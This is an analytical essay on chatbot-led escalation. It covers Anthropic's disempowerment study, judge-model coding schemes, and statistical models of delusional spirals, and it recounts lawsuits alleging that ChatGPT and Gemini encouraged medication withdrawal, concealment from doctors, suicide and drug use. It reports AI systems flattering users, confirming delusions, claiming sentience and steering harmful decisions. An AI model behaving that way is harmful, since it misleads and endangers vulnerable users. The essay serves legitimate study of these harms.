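Finally, the AI can accept a position of authority that the user offers it. Sharma and colleagues examined 539 conversations that their classifier had flagged for this. Users most often treated the AI as an expert or mentor, but some called it "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions. If the AI accepts the role, the user may take a passing suggestion as an instruction. The role is also likely to persist, because the AI's earlier replies become part of the text it works from. The classifier wasn't very precise here, since the second most common pattern among the 539 was the reverse, with users requiring the AI to call *them* master.

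### What 1.5 million conversations show

These examples come from an analysis of about 1.5 million consumer conversations held between 12 and 19 December 2025. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, first filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, then acted as the judge model (a language model that labels or scores conversations) and rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on several scales. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's rating. With only four levels, this is a lenient test, because a judge model could rate every conversation one level too high and still pass.

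The ratings measure what Sharma and colleagues call disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation leads someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values. Anthropic's summary of the study illustrates all three with a person deciding whether to quit a job. In reality distortion, Claude misleads them about how well they would suit other roles. In value judgement distortion, they start to put titles or pay above something they care about more, such as creative fulfilment. In action distortion, Claude drafts a cover letter stressing qualifications they aren't sure they have, and they send it unchanged.

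| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

These are approximate shares of all conversations. The severe rates are low, but at these rates a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion.

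The moderate rates may matter more for escalation. Sharma and colleagues reserve the severe level of action distortion for users who hand over many decisions in several areas of life. Someone an AI led to resign from one job would probably be rated moderate at most, and at that level action distortion is the most common of the three. But many of those conversations may involve no escalation, because the rating measures how much the user hands over, not whether their commitments grow.

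Sharma and colleagues separately examined whether conversations escalated. Most conversations with potential for reality distortion did, as users built more and more elaborate beliefs on the AI's confirmation. For actions, users most commonly returned with one decision after another without the decisions becoming more consequential, although a substantial number of these conversations also escalated. That counts against the idea that over-reliance on a chatbot usually involves growing commitments. However, the judge model assigned these labels to summaries of groups of similar conversations, which is a crude way to measure a trajectory. The study also treated each conversation in isolation, so a person who wrote the list on Monday and the letter in a new chat on Thursday could show up as two stable conversations.

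The judge model also rated four "amplifying factors" that might make people easier to lead. Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, appeared in about 1 in 300 conversations. Severe emotional attachment to the AI appeared in 1 in 1,200, severe dependence on it in 1 in 2,500 and severe deference to its authority in 1 in 3,900. As each factor became more severe, disempowerment potential generally became more common, and so did signs that users had acted on it. Some of this correlation could come from the method, because the same judge model rated the factors and the disempowerment from the same transcript. Disempowerment potential also varied by topic. It was moderate or severe, in at least one form, in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% for software development.

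About 270 of the 1.5 million conversations (0.018%) showed signs that action distortion had actually happened. That is roughly 2% of the 13,200 or so conversations with moderate or severe potential for it. Typically, users had sent a partner, an ex or a relative a message that Claude had drafted or coached them to write. Many regretted it at once. Some felt that the message didn't sound like them or wished they had trusted their own instincts, and some blamed Claude for what they had done. The true proportion is probably higher, because the method can only detect regret that a user expresses in the same conversation, and someone who regrets a message the next morning may well tell a friend instead. Actual reality distortion was more common, at 0.048%, but most of those users kept their new beliefs and expressed no regret.

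### Approval comes before regret

Developers have long trained chatbots partly on human approval. People rate or compare replies, the developer trains a second model to predict those judgements, and the chatbot learns to write replies that this "preference model" scores highly. This training can teach a chatbot to take over users' decisions if users like replies that do so.

Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential of any of the three types received a higher proportion of thumbs-up than the baseline. The proportion fell below the baseline when there were signs that a user had acted against their own values or adopted a judgement that wasn't theirs, but users who had adopted false beliefs still gave high ratings.

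A person who gets a finished resignation letter within seconds feels relieved, and any regret usually comes after they have rated the reply. Training on quick ratings would therefore reward the chatbot for the relief without accounting for the regret. A reply that asked "Do you want to leave, or do you want the job to change?" might score slightly lower than one that included the letter. Over many rounds of training, the chatbot would then ask less often, even if nobody at the company wanted it to lead.

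The thumbs data don't establish that this happens, though. Users rated whole conversations, so they may have liked something other than the advice, and the data don't show how they would have rated a less directive reply. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't.

Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model more directly. With Claude's help, they wrote 360 artificial prompts likely to draw a chatbot into taking over, and generated 32 replies to each. They then had the preference model choose the best reply from samples of increasing size. As the samples grew, the proportion of chosen replies that took over would rise if the model scored such replies higher than others, and fall if it scored them lower. The proportion hardly changed. This preference model, which Anthropic had trained to be helpful, honest and harmless, therefore did little to encourage leading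 but did not reliably discourage it.

That result is weaker than expected from the thumbs data, and the measurement was noisy. When two replies gave identical advice, the grading model sometimes rated one more leniently only because it added something like "but you know best". The model might be similarly lenient toward version A of the resignation conversation, where the AI says the person "doesn't have to send" the letter.

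Disempowerment potential also became more common in the rated conversations over the year, rising sharply around June 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the rise to any one cause. Training on approval could have contributed, but users may also have become more willing to discuss personal troubles. And as models improved, people may have sent fewer complaints about simple failures, which would leave a larger proportion of personal conversations in the sample.

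### When people ask to be led

Anthropic interprets the study as showing that users take much of the initiative and "are not being passively manipulated". They ask "what should I do?" and "write this for me", and usually accept the answer without objecting. On this interpretation, people give up their judgement voluntarily, and Claude goes along when it should have redirected them. The typical case would then be closer to a conversation in which the person requests every step than to version A, where the person asks only for help with a list.

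This finding may partly follow from how the study defines its terms. In the summary of the rating scale, action distortion rises as the *user* delegates more, from seeking input on minor decisions to outsourcing many of them. Someone who never asks for direction but accepts every offer might get a low rating, so we can't learn from the study how common such people are. Anthropic, which makes the product, also has an interest in the conclusion.

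But the definition can't explain the whole finding. Sharma and colleagues define reality distortion by what the AI does, such as confirming a delusion, yet users mostly sought out the confirmation and built on it in those conversations too. Anyone who claims that the chatbot does all the leading has to explain that result.

Asking for direction is different from proposing a step, however. If the person asks "So what now?" and the AI answers "Tell a colleague you trust", the person has decided that there will be a next step and the AI has chosen it. Calling the AI the initiator correctly identifies who chose the step but omits that the person wanted someone else to choose. Two conversations with the same AI-led share could differ completely in how often the person asked for direction, so an observer needs to record requests as well as proposals.

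Many of these conversations may have no single leader. The user looks for confirmation, the AI gives it, and the user builds on it and returns for more. Either side could still break this loop. The user's requests explain how the AI came to lead, but it could have responded to them differently. For example, an assistant could answer every third "what should I do?" by asking what the person hopes to achieve, which would slow things down without refusing to help.

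### What the lawsuits allege

Since 2025, several families have sued chatbot makers over deaths that they say the chatbot led the user toward. These lawsuits can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because the families' lawyers choose which messages to quote and the cases come to court because they ended badly. But they do show that the order of proposals can matter a great deal. The details below are allegations unless stated otherwise.

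On 27 October 2026, the parents of Bowen Wan sued OpenAI in a California state court. They allege that ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine without a license when it designed a schedule for coming off her seizure medication, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. Wan, a former Amazon engineer with severe epilepsy, died in Seattle in February 2026 at age 31. The official cause was sudden death from epilepsy. The New York Times obtained her full chat history, more than 270,000 messages over three years, according to *27万条消息与最后的断药计划* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

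An earlier exchange, about an antidepressant, shows how quickly the lead can shift between user and chatbot. Dupré (2026) reports in *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication* that Wan had ChatGPT draft messages asking her doctor for lower doses. The chatbot suggested that she could "start microdosing", but Wan herself asked whether they could cut the pills without telling the doctor. ChatGPT approved, replying "yes, you can absolutely do that".

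The consequences were far greater with the seizure drug, since stopping such a drug too fast can itself cause seizures. 凤凰网 reports that ChatGPT drew up a plan to reduce her daily dose to zero within weeks. After she stopped, she asked whether she should restart and taper more slowly, and the chatbot told her to stay at zero the next day. Her parents also allege that it encouraged her to hide the reduction from her doctors and explained worrying symptoms as signs of recovery. OpenAI responded that the model is no longer in service and that newer ones have improved. The court has not yet ruled on whether the company is liable.

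ChatGPT wrote the schedule, but that doesn't mean it initiated the decision to stop. A complete chat history would show which of them first raised the idea. Her question about starting again is better evidence of who was leading. She proposed going back and ChatGPT proposed going on, so ChatGPT was leading at that point, even if the whole plan had been her idea. A method that counted only steps forward would miss this.

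In March 2026, Joel Gavalas sued Google over the death of his 36-year-old son, Jonathan. In *Google Gemini was a deadly ‘AI wife’ for this 36-year-old* (O'Brien, 2026), the family's lawyer says Jonathan was going through a divorce and had turned to Google's chatbot Gemini for comfort and to talk about video games. The complaint attributes each later step to Gemini. According to ABA Journal's *Google's AI platform incited man’s death by suicide and ‘mass casualty' attempt*, it alleges that Gemini convinced Jonathan that it was conscious and in love with him, that he had been chosen to free it, and that his father was a foreign intelligence asset. Gemini then allegedly sent him on a violent mission near Miami's airport, which came to nothing, and afterwards urged him to take his own life. He died in early October 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to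 Suicide* describes two months of conversations, ending in what his father calls a "four-day descent".

Google says that Gemini told Jonathan it was an AI, referred him to a crisis hotline many times, and is designed not to encourage violence or suggest self-harm. It adds that AI models "are not perfect". Google describes moments when the chatbot interrupted the story, but doesn't give a different order of events. The chatbot could have interrupted the story and then resumed it in the next message. In the conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied, the AI more often confirmed users' existing beliefs than invented new ones. The early messages therefore matter most here, and it would be worth checking them to see who first suggested that Gemini was conscious.

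A third family says that ChatGPT at first refused to advise Sam Nelson, a student, on safe drug use and warned him of the dangers, according to Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose*. His parents allege that a new model, GPT-4o, began advising him in 2024. On the day of his fatal overdose in May 2025, they say, the chatbot "actively recommended" a combination of substances, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* reports. OpenAI called the death heartbreaking. It said the conversations took place on a version it has withdrawn and that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care. It later announced that it was training ChatGPT to notice "subtle or evolving cues" of risk, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After Teen’s Fatal Overdose*.

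If the parents' account is right, the son raised the subject, and the AI took the lead only after the company had changed the model. EMARKETER's *New ChatGPT medical advice lawsuit tests limits of AI health disclaimers* describes a similar claim by a man who survived a pulmonary embolism. ChatGPT first told him to see a physician, but later allegedly encouraged him to ignore friends and relatives who urged him to get care. A single label for a whole conversation history would hide such a change.

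The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025. Their complaint alleges that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times and that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged more than 200 mentions by Adam, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. OpenAI expressed its sympathy and said it was reviewing the filing. The ratio is about six to one, but the two figures may not be comparable because the monitoring system could have missed some of Adam's mentions. A chatbot also mentions suicide when it discourages it or recommends a helpline. To work out who led, someone would have to establish the purpose of each mention and who raised the subject first.

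## Marking each step and who proposed it

Two readers need a written procedure they can apply separately to the same transcript to establish who first raised a subject and for what purpose. The coder, who may be a person or a judge model, splits the conversation into messages and marks each commitment step. For each step, the coder rates its size, looks back for its first mention, and records who initiated it and whether the user hesitated, agreed or acted. Existing coding schemes cover parts of this procedure, and some of those parts predate chatbots.

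### From messages to commitment steps

ChatGPT exports a conversation as a branching tree, with a new branch wherever the user edited a message or asked for another answer, so a coder must decide which branches to read. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, kept one branch per conversation, which suited their purpose. A coder working out who led would also want the discarded branches, because a user who regenerated a reply until the AI proposed sending the letter did more of the leading than the kept branch shows.

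One AI reply can reassure the person, supply a draft and offer something further, so the coder also has to identify what each part of a message does. Speech-act theory, which the philosopher J. L. Austin founded and John Searle developed, has categories for this. A directive tries to get the listener to do something ("Tell a colleague you trust"). A commissive commits the speaker to an action ("I'll send it tonight"). The coder can start by looking for directives from the AI and commissives from the person. Grammar is a poor guide because suggestions can be phrased as questions, as in "Have you thought about telling someone?"

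An offer from the AI can escalate a person's commitments even though it is strictly a commissive, a statement that commits the speaker to do something. If the AI asks, "Shall I turn this into a letter?" and the person says yes, the AI does the work, but the person ends up with a resignation letter. A coder who searched the AI's messages only for directives would miss the offer.

Telling an employer "I resign" is a speech act because the words themselves carry out the resignation. Typing them to a chatbot does not, so the coder should identify a step by what has changed for the person. If the person announces a step and then takes it, the coder should count one step and record both moments. The coder should also record refused proposals and attempts to go back, such as Bowen Wan's question about restarting her medication, though neither counts as a commitment step.

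The coder can measure the size of a step by ordering levels of commitment from lowest to highest and counting how many the person moves up. Each step in the resignation conversation moves the person up one level. The coder needs to rate separately how hard each step is to undo.

*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) provides a usable model for recording the person's response. Its instructions for labelling user replies distinguish explicit approval, implicit acceptance by carrying on, partial acceptance with corrections, and rejection. A record of commitments also needs to separate agreeing from acting and include a label for hesitation, because an AI that pushes on after "I'm not sure" behaves differently from one that stops to ask why.

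### Initiative in dialogue

Identifying who proposed each step is harder. Linguists have a related concept, initiative, which *A Large-Scale Analysis of Mixed Initiative in Information-Seeking Dialogues for Conversational Search* (2021) defines as control over the direction of the dialogue. The same paper credits Marilyn Walker and Steve Whittaker with the first systematic study of how initiative passes between speakers.

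Walker and Whittaker (1990), in *Mixed Initiative in Dialogue*, analysed 1,862 turns of conversation between people, taken from a radio programme about money, calls to a software helpline, and sessions in which an instructor guided someone through assembling a plastic water pump. They sorted utterances into assertions, commands, questions and prompts such as "okay" or "uh-huh". Whoever makes an assertion, gives a command or asks a question controls the conversation at that point, while a prompt leaves control with the other speaker. Some replies are exceptions. For example, someone who only answers a question doesn't take control.

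The instructors controlled 91% of the turns in the pump sessions. The experts controlled 60% on the radio programme and 51% on the helpline, where the callers had information that the experts lacked. So a high figure for an AI isn't suspicious in itself. A figure approaching the pump instructors' would be more worrying in a conversation about someone's own job, which the person knows more about than the AI does.

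Walker and Whittaker also observed that a speaker stays in control partly because the other speaker allows it. In the pump sessions, the apprentices made 73% of the interruptions, often because a part didn't fit. A chatbot user who only types "ok" never interrupts in this sense.

These rules fail when a person asks for direction, because they assign control differently for the same advice. If the person asks "So what now?", the question puts them in control. They keep control if the AI answers "Many people tell a colleague at this point", because that is an assertion in reply to a question. If the AI answers "Tell a colleague", control passes to the AI, because that is a command.

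*Tracking Initiative in Collaborative Dialogue Interactions* (Chu-Carroll and Brown, 1997) addresses part of this problem by dividing initiative into two kinds. A speaker has the dialogue initiative when they lead the talk, and the task initiative when they propose what to do. In the paper's example, a student wants to take a particular course. An adviser who points out that the student lacks a prerequisite takes over the dialogue initiative. If the adviser also recommends a different course, they take the task initiative too. In the railway-planning dialogues that Chu-Carroll and Brown labelled, different speakers held the two kinds of initiative in about a quarter of turns.

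Task initiative is much closer than dialogue initiative to what a coder of commitment steps needs. An AI that calls a manager's behaviour "gaslighting" leads the conversation without proposing anything, and the coder can note that separately. Chu-Carroll and Brown also treat "Any suggestions?" as a signal that the speaker is handing over both kinds of initiative. By that reasoning, if a person asks "So what now?" and the AI names a step, the coder would mark the AI as the initiator and note that the person asked for direction.

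In *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) applied a similar idea to about 825,000 exchanges donated by 300 ChatGPT users. They used GPT-4o to label whether each reply ended with a follow-up question or a request for information, and whether the user went along with it. Users went along in 18.3% of exchanges and didn't in 24.6%, so ChatGPT's attempts to steer the conversation succeeded about 43% of the time. The remaining 57.1% of exchanges contained no such attempt. The share of conversations with at least one successful attempt rose from about 11% to almost 50% after the release of GPT-4o.

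That is a large change in who sets the direction, but many of these successes are trivial. For example, a user who tells ChatGPT their city because it asked counts as steered. The labels also cover only the end of each reply, so they miss proposals made in the middle.

### The resignation conversation, coded

With these distinctions, a coder can fill in a record for both versions of the resignation conversation.

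| Step | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Private list | Person asks for help with it; AI helps | AI suggests it; person writes it |
| Draft letter | AI offers to write it; person accepts | AI suggests it; person accepts |
| Telling a colleague | AI suggests it; person does it | Person announces it; AI agrees |
| Sending the letter | AI suggests it; person does it | Person announces it; AI agrees and corrects the date |

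With equal weight for every step, the AI-led share is again 3/4 (75%) for version A and 2/4 (50%) for version B. This measure is illustrative. It has no validated threshold for classifying a conversation as AI-led, and with only four steps, changing one label moves the share by 25 percentage points.

The step of sending the letter shows how easily a label can change. In version A, the AI first mentions sending when it offers the draft, two steps before it proposes sending. The coder should record both moments but choose the initiator by the proposal, since otherwise an AI that first mentioned an act to warn against it would count as having suggested it. In version B, offering to draft a resignation letter could be read as already proposing to send one, in which case the AI also initiated the last step and version B scores 75% too. The two versions get different scores if a proposal must put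 forward the act itself, not just something that makes the act easier, but this rule gives too little weight to the AI's part in making the act easier.

### Wishes, menus, hints and memories

Suppose a person says "I can't go on like this" and the AI replies "You could hand in your notice on Friday." The person wanted a change, but the AI proposed resigning, when a transfer, a holiday or a complaint to the manager would also have fitted what the person said. Moore and colleagues summarise a similar chat log, in which a user asked for mind-blowing insights about philosophy and reality and the chatbot produced a new framework of physics called "Stillness Wave Theory", which the two then developed together. If a coder names only the user as the source, because the user asked for something of the kind, the record won't show that the theory came from the chatbot. It is better to record the source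 of the aim and the source of the act separately, and to calculate the AI-led share from the source of the act.

A step is harder to credit to one side when the person picks it from a menu of options the AI offered. An AI might list a talk with the manager, a transfer and resignation, and the person might pick resignation. If nobody had mentioned resigning before, the AI proposed it, but the person chose it over two alternatives. The AI deserves more of the credit if it favoured that option, for instance by describing it at greater length or offering to draft only the resignation letter. If the menu was even-handed, the coder could calculate the AI-led share twice, crediting the step first to the AI and then to the person. If the suggestion to tell a colleague in version A had come from such a menu, the share would range from 50% if the person gets the credit to 75% if the AI does.

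The person may also ask for something the AI has hinted at. The AI says "Some people find that writing the letter takes a weight off," and the person asks "Could you write mine?" Taken literally, the AI made a statement and the person made a request. With hindsight, though, almost any earlier remark can look like a hint. To guard against this, another coder can read the remark and everything before it, but nothing after, and say what act it suggests, if any. If that coder says "writing a resignation letter", the AI is the initiator.

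Memory from earlier sessions can mislead a coder about who proposed a step. When the AI opens with "Shall we do that letter you mentioned?", it seems to be proposing the letter, although the person may have raised it last week. Conversely, one user in the same collection of logs asked a chatbot for a ritual message that would preserve its personality, then pasted the message into many new conversations. Each of those conversations shows the user sending words that the chatbot wrote. The coder therefore needs the earlier sessions and whatever the system has stored about the person. Without them, "unknown" is a more honest label than a guess, and the coder can again report a range.

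### Twenty-eight codes for delusional conversations

The most detailed coding of harmful chatbot conversations so far concerns delusions. Moore and colleagues collected 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, psychological harm from using chatbots. The team read samples, drew up 53 codes and reduced them to 28, each with a description and examples. The codes cover both what the user does, such as expressing suicidal thoughts or treating the chatbot as a person, and what the chatbot does, such as claiming to be sentient or telling the user that their ideas have grand significance.

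A Gemini model then read every message, together with the three before it, and scored how well each code fitted from 0 to 10. A score of at least 7 counted as a match, except for codes about harm and a few others, which required at least 9. To validate the labels, the researchers took 20 messages for each code, 10 flagged by the model and 10 chosen at random, and had three people judge each one. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when coders agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.613 among the people and 0.566 between the model and the human majority. The model matched the majority on 77.9% of the 560 messages.

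Its errors were mostly false alarms. Among the randomly drawn messages, it raised 49 flags, and the human majority confirmed only 19. The headline percentages could therefore be far off, especially the 37.5% of chatbot messages that attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas, because that code was among the less reliable ones. Two people checked by hand every message flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts, and confirmed 69 of 81 flags for suicidal thoughts and 82 of 133 for violent thoughts.

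Some codes were more common in long conversations. After a message in which either party expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages at the same relative point. After a chatbot claimed or implied sentience, the rest was more than 50% longer. These correlations don't establish the cause. Romantic talk may keep people chatting, or people who are already attached to a chatbot may both talk longer and prompt more romantic talk. The results also don't show that these messages became more frequent as a conversation went on.

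A later experiment comes closer to showing what causes the chatbot's behaviour. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) replayed parts of these logs to newer models and varied how much of the earlier conversation each model received. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, the rate at which models failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1% with 350 more messages of history. Adding 100 messages raised delusional behaviour by about 4 percentage points and relationship-affirming behaviour by about 6, even after adjusting for how often the chatbot had already behaved that way. The judge model used the same instructions as in the earlier study, so it may make the same kinds of mistake.

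### Eight risk factors and a cheaper detector

Having a large model check every message against every code is expensive. A Microsoft team has proposed a cheaper approach that labels only the AI's replies. In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue that a monitor can't observe psychological harm directly, because such harm depends on the person and may build up slowly, so they look for eight behaviours by the AI. Four are claims to have consciousness, human experiences, a physical body or emotions. The others are encouraging attachment to itself, presenting itself as a replacement for people, promising unconditional agreement, and helping the user violate someone's privacy.

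Their best detector is a two-stage cascade. First, a simple statistical model converts each reply to numbers and picks out the likely cases. Its threshold is set low enough to catch at least 90% of the true cases in the tuning data. A language model then judges only those likely cases, three times each, and the majority verdict is used. On replies held back for testing, averaged over the eight behaviours, 86% of the cascade's flags were correct and it found 76% of the true cases. On ordinary conversations from a public collection, it made 97.1% fewer calls to the language model than judging every reply would have required. Someone coding commitment steps could use the same design, with a simple model to find possible proposals and a language model to search the history for who raised each one.

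Akpinar and colleagues also ran the cascade on 6,237 assistant turns from 705 conversations in the DelusionEval data and found that the flags clustered. When the AI encouraged attachment in one reply, it was 7.3 times as likely as usual to do so in the next, and when it claimed emotion, it was 3.6 times as likely to do so again. Different risk factors also tended to appear in the same reply.

This supports judging conversations as a whole, but it doesn't show escalation. If a few conversations are full of such replies and most have none, flags will cluster even when their order within each conversation is random. Shuffling the replies within each conversation and repeating the calculation would distinguish escalation from this uneven spread across conversations. The data also came from only 18 users, and the DelusionEval team had selected the excerpts because they contained troubling behaviour.

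### What these schemes leave out

Neither scheme records who proposed an act first. Akpinar and colleagues' detector evaluates only the AI's replies, so it can't compare them with the user's messages. It should flag nothing in either version of the resignation conversation, since the AI never claims feelings or promises to agree with everything.

Moore and colleagues coded messages from both the user and the chatbot and measured which codes tend to follow which. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to do the same within three messages. But the two may have been exchanging such messages for hours by then, so this doesn't identify who began. Their code for facilitating violence applies whether or not the user had indicated any plan, so it doesn't make the distinction most needed for identifying who began. The judge model also had only three earlier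 messages as context, too few to find a proposal made an hour before. The instructions for many codes exclude text that the chatbot drafts for the user to send to someone else, which would exclude the resignation letter. These choices suit the study's aim of describing delusional conversations. Some of the same researchers have separately modelled who drives false beliefs forward, but that work is more about influence than about who proposed something first.

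### When coders disagree

A judge model is trained or tested on human labels, so it is hard to show that it is more accurate than those labels. For *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), two researchers labelled 300 chatbot conversations by whether the user's task was completed. They agreed on 62%, but would have agreed on about 49% by chance, so kappa was only 0.25. The judge model's kappa was 0.29 with one researcher and 0.12 with the other, so how good it looked depended on whose labels counted as correct. Much of the researchers' disagreement came from conversations without a real task, such as one where the user says "Hi" and leaves. A written rule could settle those cases, just as a rule about hints could settle many disputes over who proposed a step.

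Coders may find it especially hard to agree on who proposed an action. Chu-Carroll and Brown's three coders had a kappa of 0.57 for task initiative, compared with 0.69 for dialogue initiative. The 0.57 may understate their agreement, because one party held the task initiative in about 96% of turns, and kappa can be low even when coders mostly agree if one label is so common. Karnam and colleagues report a kappa of 0.834 for their narrower question about follow-ups, but GPT-4o matched the final human labels on that question only 75% of the time.

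Agreement among human coders doesn't guarantee a good judge model either. In Moore and colleagues' validation, people agreed closely on which messages facilitated violence (0.88), but the model's agreement with them was only 0.30. The researchers say the model may have been right about one message that all three human coders had rejected. The validation used only 20 messages per code, so all these figures are rough.

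If a judge model identifies the right initiator three times in four, and its errors are independent and equally likely in both directions, version A's expected AI-led share falls from 75% to 62.5% while version B's stays at 50%, which halves the difference between them. The chance that all four labels in a conversation are right is about 32%. A researcher who knows the error rate can correct the average across thousands of conversations, but not the labels in a single conversation, which a person would have to check by reading the transcript.

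## Estimating who influenced whom

Whoever proposes a step first may have little effect on whether the person takes it. In version A of the resignation conversation, the AI suggests telling a colleague. If the person already planned to tell that colleague, the suggestion made no difference. In version B, the person announces that they will send the letter, but there might have been no letter without the AI's earlier suggestion. The record of who proposed each step would be the same whether or not the AI's suggestions changed what the person did.

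A transcript can't show that the AI influenced the person, because influence means that the person would otherwise have acted differently. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers about 38,000 conversations in which people asked Claude what to do in their own lives, but notes that the transcripts don't show whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom these people would have asked instead. Researchers can study influence indirectly by testing whether one party's messages help predict the other's, or by rerunning part of a conversation with a different reply.

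### Granger causality

In 1969, the economist Clive Granger proposed a test based on prediction. One series of events "Granger-causes" another if its past improves predictions of the other series beyond what that series' own past allows. Suppose a researcher uses a person's earlier messages to predict whether their next one will mention quitting. If adding the AI's earlier messages improves the prediction, the AI's messages Granger-cause the person's. Without the comparison with the person's own past, any AI that echoed its user would look influential, because both would be talking about quitting.

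Despite its name, Granger causality doesn't establish that one thing causes another. Weather forecasts help predict rain better than past rainfall alone, but they don't make it rain. Similarly, if an AI notices early signs that someone wants to leave and mentions leaving before they do, its messages will help predict what the person says next even if they have no effect on the person.

### The feedback loop and its rival

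Researchers have used this test mainly on delusions, where they disagree about whether chatbots contribute at all. In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025) propose that users and chatbots amplify each other's false beliefs. A user voices a suspicion and the chatbot agrees. The user becomes more confident and says so, and the chatbot agrees more strongly because its replies depend on the conversation so far. Two of the paper's authors work in British mental health clinics and report seeing similar patterns in people with emerging psychosis and mania.

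The researchers illustrated the idea with 300 simulated ten-turn conversations about a worrying event at work. One copy of GPT-4o-mini played a user with some degree of paranoia, and another played a chatbot with one of six personalities, from paranoia-reinforcing to inquisitive. Paranoia on either side increased paranoia on the other. But the researchers had written both the user's paranoia and the chatbot's personality into the instructions, and no human took part. They call many aspects of their proposal speculative.

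A formal model suggests that the loop doesn't require a vulnerable user. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulates a perfectly rational user, meaning one who updates beliefs by the rules of probability. A chatbot that keeps agreeing can still lead this user into a false belief. It can do so even while stating only true facts, by selecting the ones that confirm what the user suspects. The model shows that such a spiral is possible, but doesn't estimate how often it happens to real people.

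Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, describe the rival view that users would have followed the same course whatever the chatbot said, citing a 2025 case report by Joseph Pierre and colleagues. They note that radio and television have long supplied the content of people's delusions without necessarily causing them. The available evidence doesn't rule this view out. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) points out that, without systematic research, nobody knows what most of the people in the reported cases are suffering from. If someone was already becoming ill, the chatbot may have done little more than supply the content of their delusions.

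### Four pathways in 390,447 messages

Mehta and colleagues tested the two views on chat logs from 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. A language model labelled whether each of the 390,447 messages endorsed a delusion, using the approach behind Moore and colleagues' codes. The statistical model allowed for four pathways of influence: from chatbot to user, from user to chatbot, and from each one's earlier messages to their own later ones.

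For the user's message number $t$, the model is

$$\log\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} = \alpha_H + \beta_{CH}\,z_{CH,t} + \beta_{HH}\,z_{HH,t}$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability that the message endorses a delusion. The left-hand side is the log-odds, which is zero when the probability is one half. Adding 0.69 to it doubles the odds. The term $\alpha_H$ is the user's baseline, $z_{CH,t}$ is the remaining influence of the chatbot's earlier delusional messages, and $z_{HH,t}$ is the remaining influence of the user's own. The two $\beta$ coefficients weight these two influences. A matching equation for the chatbot's messages contains the user's influence on the chatbot ($HC$) and the chatbot's influence on itself ($CC$).

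Each delusional message gives the relevant $z$ a push, or impulse, which then fades:

$$z_t = e^{-\lambda}\,(z_{t-1} + u_t)$$

Here, $u_t$ counts the new delusional messages and $\lambda$ is the decay rate. An impulse falls by half after $\ln 2/\lambda$ messages from the speaker being influenced. If new impulses arrive before the old ones have faded, they add up. Every $z$ resets to zero when a new conversation starts.

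To test the rival view, Mehta and colleagues refitted the model without the pathway from chatbot to user. The log-likelihood, which measures how well a model fits the data, fell from −128,698.67 to −130,192.91. Twice the difference gives a likelihood-ratio statistic of 2,988.49. If the chatbot's messages added nothing to the prediction, a value above about 16 would occur less than once in a thousand times.

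That is overwhelming evidence of a statistical link, but with this many messages even a weak link would produce a large statistic. Across the 180,921 user messages, the full model gave the correct label a probability about 0.8% higher on geometric average. The coefficients are a better guide to the size of the influence.

| Pathway | Coefficient β | Half-life in turns | Odds of a delusional next message multiply by | Average accumulated influence (log-odds) |
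|---|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 3.5 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 1.7 | 0.38 |
| User to self | 1.01 | 2.40 | 2.1 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot to itself | 1.25 | 2.52 | 2.6 | 1.09 |

The coefficients overstate the difference between the user's influence on the chatbot and the chatbot's influence on the user, because the effect of a message has already decayed for one turn by the time it reaches the next message. For a typical participant in a conversation with no delusional messages so far, one delusional message from the user raises the chance that the chatbot's next message endorses a delusion from about 7% to about 21%. One delusional message from the chatbot raises the chance for the user's next message from about 5% to about 8%.

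The user's influence also fades faster, with a decay rate of 1.51 against 0.86 for the chatbot's. After $k$ turns the two are equal when

$$5.68\,e^{-1.51k} = 1.25\,e^{-0.86k}, \quad\text{so}\quad k = \frac{\ln(5.68/1.25)}{1.51-0.86} \approx 2.3$$

From the third message on, the chatbot's influence is larger than the user's. Mehta and colleagues conclude that people have a strong, brief influence and chatbots a longer-lasting one. But by the time the two influences are equal, each raises the odds of a delusional message by less than a fifth. Summed over all later turns, one delusional message from a user still adds more to the chatbot's log-odds (about 1.6) than one from a chatbot adds to the user's (about 0.9).

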